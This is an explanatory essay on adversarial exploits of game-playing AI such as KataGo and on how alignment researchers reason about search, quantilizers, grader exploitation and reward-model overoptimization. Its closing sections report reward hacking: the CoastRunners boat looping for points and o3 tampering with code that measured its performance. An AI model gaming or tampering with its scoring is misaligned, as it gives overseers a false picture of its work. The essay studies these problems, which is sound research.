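In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when the network used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about 50% to its training compute. Against the same network, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured a ring of stones, but in a slightly different way. The defence increased the compute needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues think much more training on such positions might eventually make attacks impractical.

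In 2024, Tom Tseng, who also worked on the attack, and several colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made positions, alternating between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them, and replacing the usual type of network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring attack.

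### Strong on average, weak in places

Strength against ordinary opponents depends mostly on positions that come up often. Suppose one ordinary game in 100,000 reaches a position that KataGo badly misjudges and always loses from. This lowers its win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, too little for any normal match to detect. But an opponent that can reach such a position in every game would win every game.

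Self-play may not correct the error, because the same network plays both sides. If it rates a ring of stones as safe, it rarely attacks one, so few of the games include a capture of the ring. The value estimate can then be accurate for nearly every position in the training data and still be completely wrong about the ring. A longer search helps only once it gets close to the actual capture, because the network makes the same mistake in most positions with the ring.

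Choosing the highest-rated move tends to favor overrated moves, even when no opponent is trying to exploit this. Here an opponent also learns which positions KataGo overrates and steers the game toward them.

Accurate training data doesn't remove the problem either if it covers only some positions. Kong and colleagues also trained agents on Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a board and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. With the solver's best moves as an extra training target, their agent played perfectly in all 60 test games on a 10×11 board, but it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 randomly chosen positions.

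### Learned best responses

Researchers can calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly for small poker games, but Go is far too large for that. A trained adversary's results give a lower bound, because the best possible opponent must do at least as well.

With wins worth +1, losses worth −1 and each side playing both colours equally often, perfect play would average 0. The 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 simulations is an average of 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. Timbers and colleagues tested a similar method, called approximate best response, on a copy of AlphaZero for Go. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent trained with this method won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 simulations. AlphaZero's exploitability was therefore at least 0.80 without search and at least 0.30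 with 800 simulations.

The smaller bound doesn't prove that search made AlphaZero less exploitable, because the trained opponent may have failed to find the best attack. Similarly, a defence may still be exploitable even if an adversary can't beat it. The adversary first lost all 50 games to KataGo's retrained network, which gave no evidence that the network was exploitable. After more training, it won 47% of its games against the network at 4,096 simulations. This still gave no positive bound on this scale, because the adversary lost slightly more games than it won. But the adversary loses to amateurs, so winning almost half its games against a superhuman program shows that the program still had the weakness.

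## What the alignment debate infers from game search

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often argue from programs like AlphaGo but draw different conclusions. Some argue that more search means more optimization, which magnifies any gap between the scored goal and the intended one. Others argue that a capable agent need not search for whatever its evaluation rates highest, and that comparing every possible option and picking the highest-rated one is a poor model of how such an agent would think.

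### Small gaps and strong optimization

*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) makes the first case with random numbers. A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 3 times in 100,000, but the largest of a million such numbers almost always exceeds 4. Search therefore makes very unlikely results nearly certain. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes a similar point about computer security. A component that would never fail on random inputs can fail once someone looks for an input that breaks it, and the optimization matters more than the adversary.

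Garrabrant's other example has a slightly wrong goal. One search draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. Another does the same with 0.501. The first search is equally likely to pick a number from either end unless it draws one above 0.998, and the second unless it draws one below 0.002, so the chances are easy to work out.

| Numbers drawn | Pick is near 1, target 0.499 | Pick is near 1, target 0.501 |
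|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

The error in the target hardly matters with ten draws, but it determines the outcome with 10,000. Garrabrant concludes that under strong optimization, people need mathematical precision to get even an approximately correct result.

Neither example shows that the result is bad, though. The unlikely option that search finds can be good, as AlphaGo's 37th move apparently was. Someone who wanted a number far from 0.501 and got 1 has lost almost nothing, since 1 is 0.499 away and the best possible answer is 0.501 away. In general, if no estimate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the option with the highest estimate is worth at most $2\varepsilon$ less than the best one, however many options the agent searches.

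If the gap between an evaluation and the true objective is small everywhere, it stays small under optimization, so the claim that optimization magnifies *any* gap is too strong. Problems arise when an evaluation is accurate on average but badly wrong in a few places, because search can find those places. KataGo's evaluation of ring-shaped groups had this flaw. A score that leaves out something people care about has it too, since nothing in the score stops the omitted thing from getting much worse. The argument therefore depends on the evaluation having large errors somewhere, but it doesn't require unlimited search. Rarer errors take more search to reach.

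### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to cap this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base probability, and samples from the actions it kept. At $q = 1$ it copies the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes an argmax.

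No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, the expected cost under the quantilizer $Q$ and the base distribution $\gamma$ therefore satisfies

$$E_Q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c].$$

The $1/q$ bound holds even if the cost function is unknown. With $q = 0.01$, a disaster that the base distribution would cause once in a million decisions happens at most once in 10,000. Best-of-$n$ sampling has the same guarantee with $n$ in place of $1/q$, because each of its $n$ draws comes from the base distribution.

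The cap would have helped in the invented example where one estimate in 1,000 is far too high and the rest are exact. Choosing the option with the highest estimate out of 10,000 yields an average true value of 0. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ gets about 2.4, and more computation doesn't lower that. But with $q = 0.001$ it keeps only overrated actions, so the designer needs some idea of how common the errors are.

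The cap also limits how often the agent plays good moves that are unlikely under the base distribution. If AlphaGo's prior gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ and that prior as its base distribution would have played it at most 1% of the time.

Quantilizing repeatedly also weakens the guarantee. An agent that quantilizes each of 40 moves separately with $q = 0.5$ can make a particular sequence of moves $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Retraining the base distribution on the quantilizer's own choices compounds the increase in the same way, much as AlphaZero drifts from its original network. To keep the bound, a designer has to quantilize over whole plans and keep the base distribution fixed.

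### Agents that don't look for their own blind spots

Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, accept that a strong search finds the errors in its evaluation. They think designers should therefore stop building agents around such a search. Their example is an AI meant to make diamonds. An *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the actor cares only about getting a high grade. The smarter the actor is, the better it is at finding plans that fool the grader. An agent that takes an argmax over all possible plans has the same problem.

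One thought experiment compares two children. One values working hard, and the other values whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. The second child discovers that spending time near the gym teacher improves his rating, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. Later he finds that scribbling strange symbols and tilting his head scores 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child can make mistakes about how to work hard, but he has no reason to look for tricks like these.

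Turner doesn't object to planning. Someone who thinks of three plans and chooses the most appealing one uses a grader without trying to produce the highest possible grade. He expects that an agent that can reflect on its own thinking will avoid lines of thought likely to fool it, because being fooled would get it less of what it wants.

In the discussion, Wei Dai objected that an AI that doesn't at least approximately argmax would lose a fair competition with one that does. Turner answered that argmax wastes computation, because the agent has to keep its own search from exploiting errors in its evaluation. Results from games partly support both views. The Stratego program Ataraxos became far weaker when it chose the highest-valued move without being anchored to its trained policy, so the near-argmax version lost. But longer searches usually win in chess, Go and Hex, and Stockfish leads computer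 chess without any policy network. Competition seems to favor agents that search selectively and search more, which is weaker than Dai's claim but still somewhat worrying.

Another reply was that planning is too useful to give up without a substitute. Dai also pointed out that people consider few plans and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. Turner thought many of these cases involve other people optimizing ideas to win converts, but he took the examples as evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had assumed.

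An agent isn't much safer just because it considers only a few plans, since some process had to produce those plans. AlphaZero's network can pick a move without looking ahead, but that move still reflects millions of searches from training. Counting the options an agent examines at decision time can therefore badly understate the optimization behind its choice.

Commenters also disagreed about whether realistic agents would use a softmax instead of an argmax. One argued that a softmax avoids selecting for noise when estimates of the far future are uncertain. Another replied that a softmax behaves like an argmax when one option looks much better than the rest. Ataraxos's formula supports both arguments. A lead of 0.05 in value makes a move about 10 times as likely, while a lead of 0.5 makes it about 7 billion times as likely, so a softmax protects against small errors but not large ones.

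The strongest version of Turner's argument, in which the agent is bound to find the input that most fools its grader, needs nearly unlimited search, but a milder version doesn't. In Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban test, five simulations without the prior were enough to make an agent play much worse than its network did alone.

### AlphaGo Zero as a model for alignment

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) draws a more hopeful lesson from AlphaGo Zero's training loop, in which the network learns to imitate its own searches. He suggests replacing tree search with another way of using a weak policy many times to get better judgments. A question-answering system might break a question into parts, answer each one, and combine the answers. Training would then teach the system to give the combined answer directly.

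If each round makes the policy more capable without changing its goals, many rounds could produce a policy that is both powerful and aligned. Christiano says that tree search for a simple goal in the real world would not meet this condition. He thinks letting a policy "think longer" might, if the policy starts out close enough to aligned.

The argument is an induction, so both steps in each round have to preserve alignment. Results in Go can't show whether they do. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) notes that Go has a single measure of success, which doesn't separate alignment from capability. DeepMind could test a new AlphaGo Zero network by playing 400 games against the old one, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an assistant's aims have shifted slightly.

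In an objection published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Each part could carry out a piece of a powerful optimization algorithm without understanding the algorithm or knowing whether someone is using it for good or evil. He therefore wants Christiano to state a narrower assumption that is true.

A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out another difference, which is that someone eventually wins the game however badly the players move, and this keeps AlphaGo Zero's policy tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense than amplification in general. But KataGo's network still misjudged the rings, even though its self-play always had the correct final score, because they seldom arose.

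### What an exact score can and can't show

An agent's value estimate can mispredict the winner, or winning can differ from what the developers wanted, and these two errors are easy to confuse. Board games are excellent for studying the first because the rules determine who won, but the second doesn't arise in them, since the developers of a chess engine want it to win at chess.

Training on lost games can correct a value estimate that is too high, but if the final score rewards the wrong goal, playing more games only makes the agent better at pursuing that goal.

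A game can show this second problem if an agent can score well without achieving the game's purpose. Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average and never finished the race. Training produced this behaviour without any search at test time, so the result doesn't measure how the damage grows with the search budget.

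Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured that growth for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model, a network that scores answers, stand in for true human preferences. Smaller reward models learned from its judgments, and best-of-$n$ sampling picked the answer that a smaller model liked most. The true score of the chosen answers was roughly

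$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence of the chosen answers from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and then falls, even though the smaller model's score keeps rising.

The budget at the peak is very sensitive to the quality of the scorer. By the usual formula for best-of-$n$, a peak at $d = 2$ corresponds to about 150 samples and a peak at $d = 3$ to about 22,000. This is good evidence for a moderate version of Garrabrant's claim, that some search helps but an ordinary learned evaluation can make further search harmful at a finite budget. The main caveat is that the "true" preferences also came from a neural network, and real human preferences may differ from their learned imitations in other ways.

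### Brown's argument for reasoning models

When Brown, the poker researcher, joined OpenAI in July 2023, he used results from games to argue for search in language models. He equated the gap between AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search to making pretraining about 100,000 times larger. He acknowledged that earlier search methods were specific to one game, but said a general version could have huge benefits. Answers might take a thousand times as much computation, which could still be worthwhile for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

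The figure of 100,000 depends on how much strength a tenfold increase in training adds. If it adds 500 Elo, as Jones found for Hex, closing a gap of 2,130 points takes about 18,000 times the training. If it adds 220 Elo, as Neumann and Gros found for Connect Four and Pentago, closing the gap takes about 5 billion times the training. No one has trained Go networks on that scale, and the gains might level off long before then. The figure therefore adds little to the observation that search helped AlphaGo Zero enormously.

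The general part of Brown's prediction has held up well. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as the chain got longer. Reasoning at test time is now standard in leading models.

However, this success didn't come from copying AlphaZero's search. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried Monte Carlo tree search and gave it up, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and limiting the branches left the search stuck in poor solutions. They also found it hard to train a value network that could judge a partly finished answer.

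The successful approach was reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program could check. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. During training, the answer checker serves the same purpose as the rules of Go. The checker isn't available at test time, so agreement among the model's answers replaces it, but this fails when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

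Outside games, no single tool replaces the exact simulator. A program can compute exactly what a text becomes when a word is added, but the new text doesn't show whether the reasoning is valid. An agent can run tests on code, but for an email or a business decision it has to predict what people will do, and it can't undo the action and try another.

### Exchange rates in language models

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses the charts OpenAI published with o1 to estimate how much test-time compute reinforcement learning can replace. On AIME problems, about 100 times as much test-time compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from roughly 33% to 66%. Ten times the training therefore improved accuracy about as much as three times the test-time compute. In Hex, ten times the training replaced about 15 times the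 search.

The comparison is rough. OpenAI's charts don't show absolute amounts of compute, and they cover only one model on one competition. They also leave out pretraining, which used most of the compute at the time. Training and test-time compute also aren't really separate, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning.

Ord is more sceptical of the trend than Brown. He argues that much of the recent progress came from letting models think for longer, which someone has to pay for every time a model answers a question. On this view, the gains are real but may become too expensive to extend for many everyday tasks. The objection is weaker for Brown's example of a cancer drug, where a single answer could justify a very large bill.

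Snell, Lee and colleagues compared test-time compute with model size in their 2025 conference paper *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. On competition mathematics problems, a small model with extra test-time compute could outperform a model about 14 times larger for the same total compute. This held when the small model already solved the problems some of the time and had relatively few questions to answer over its lifetime. On the hardest problems, or with many questions to answer, more pretraining was the better use of compute. The same dependence on the number of questions set the break-even point in Hex.

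Their search used a learned scorer to judge each step of a solution. On easy questions, searching more against this scorer lowered accuracy. Some of the chosen solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. The search used a few hundred samples at most, so the effect doesn't require searching anywhere near all possible answers.

Agents can also exploit a score without explicitly searching over plans. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance. It tried to cheat in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set of tasks. METR suggests that the difference arose partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function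 in the first set. Since o3 looked for ways to fool the scorer without an explicit argmax over plans, the lack of one is not a reason to take much comfort. But METR didn't test whether o3's thinking time affected the rate, and the habit may have come from training on imperfect scores, as it did for the boat in CoastRunners.
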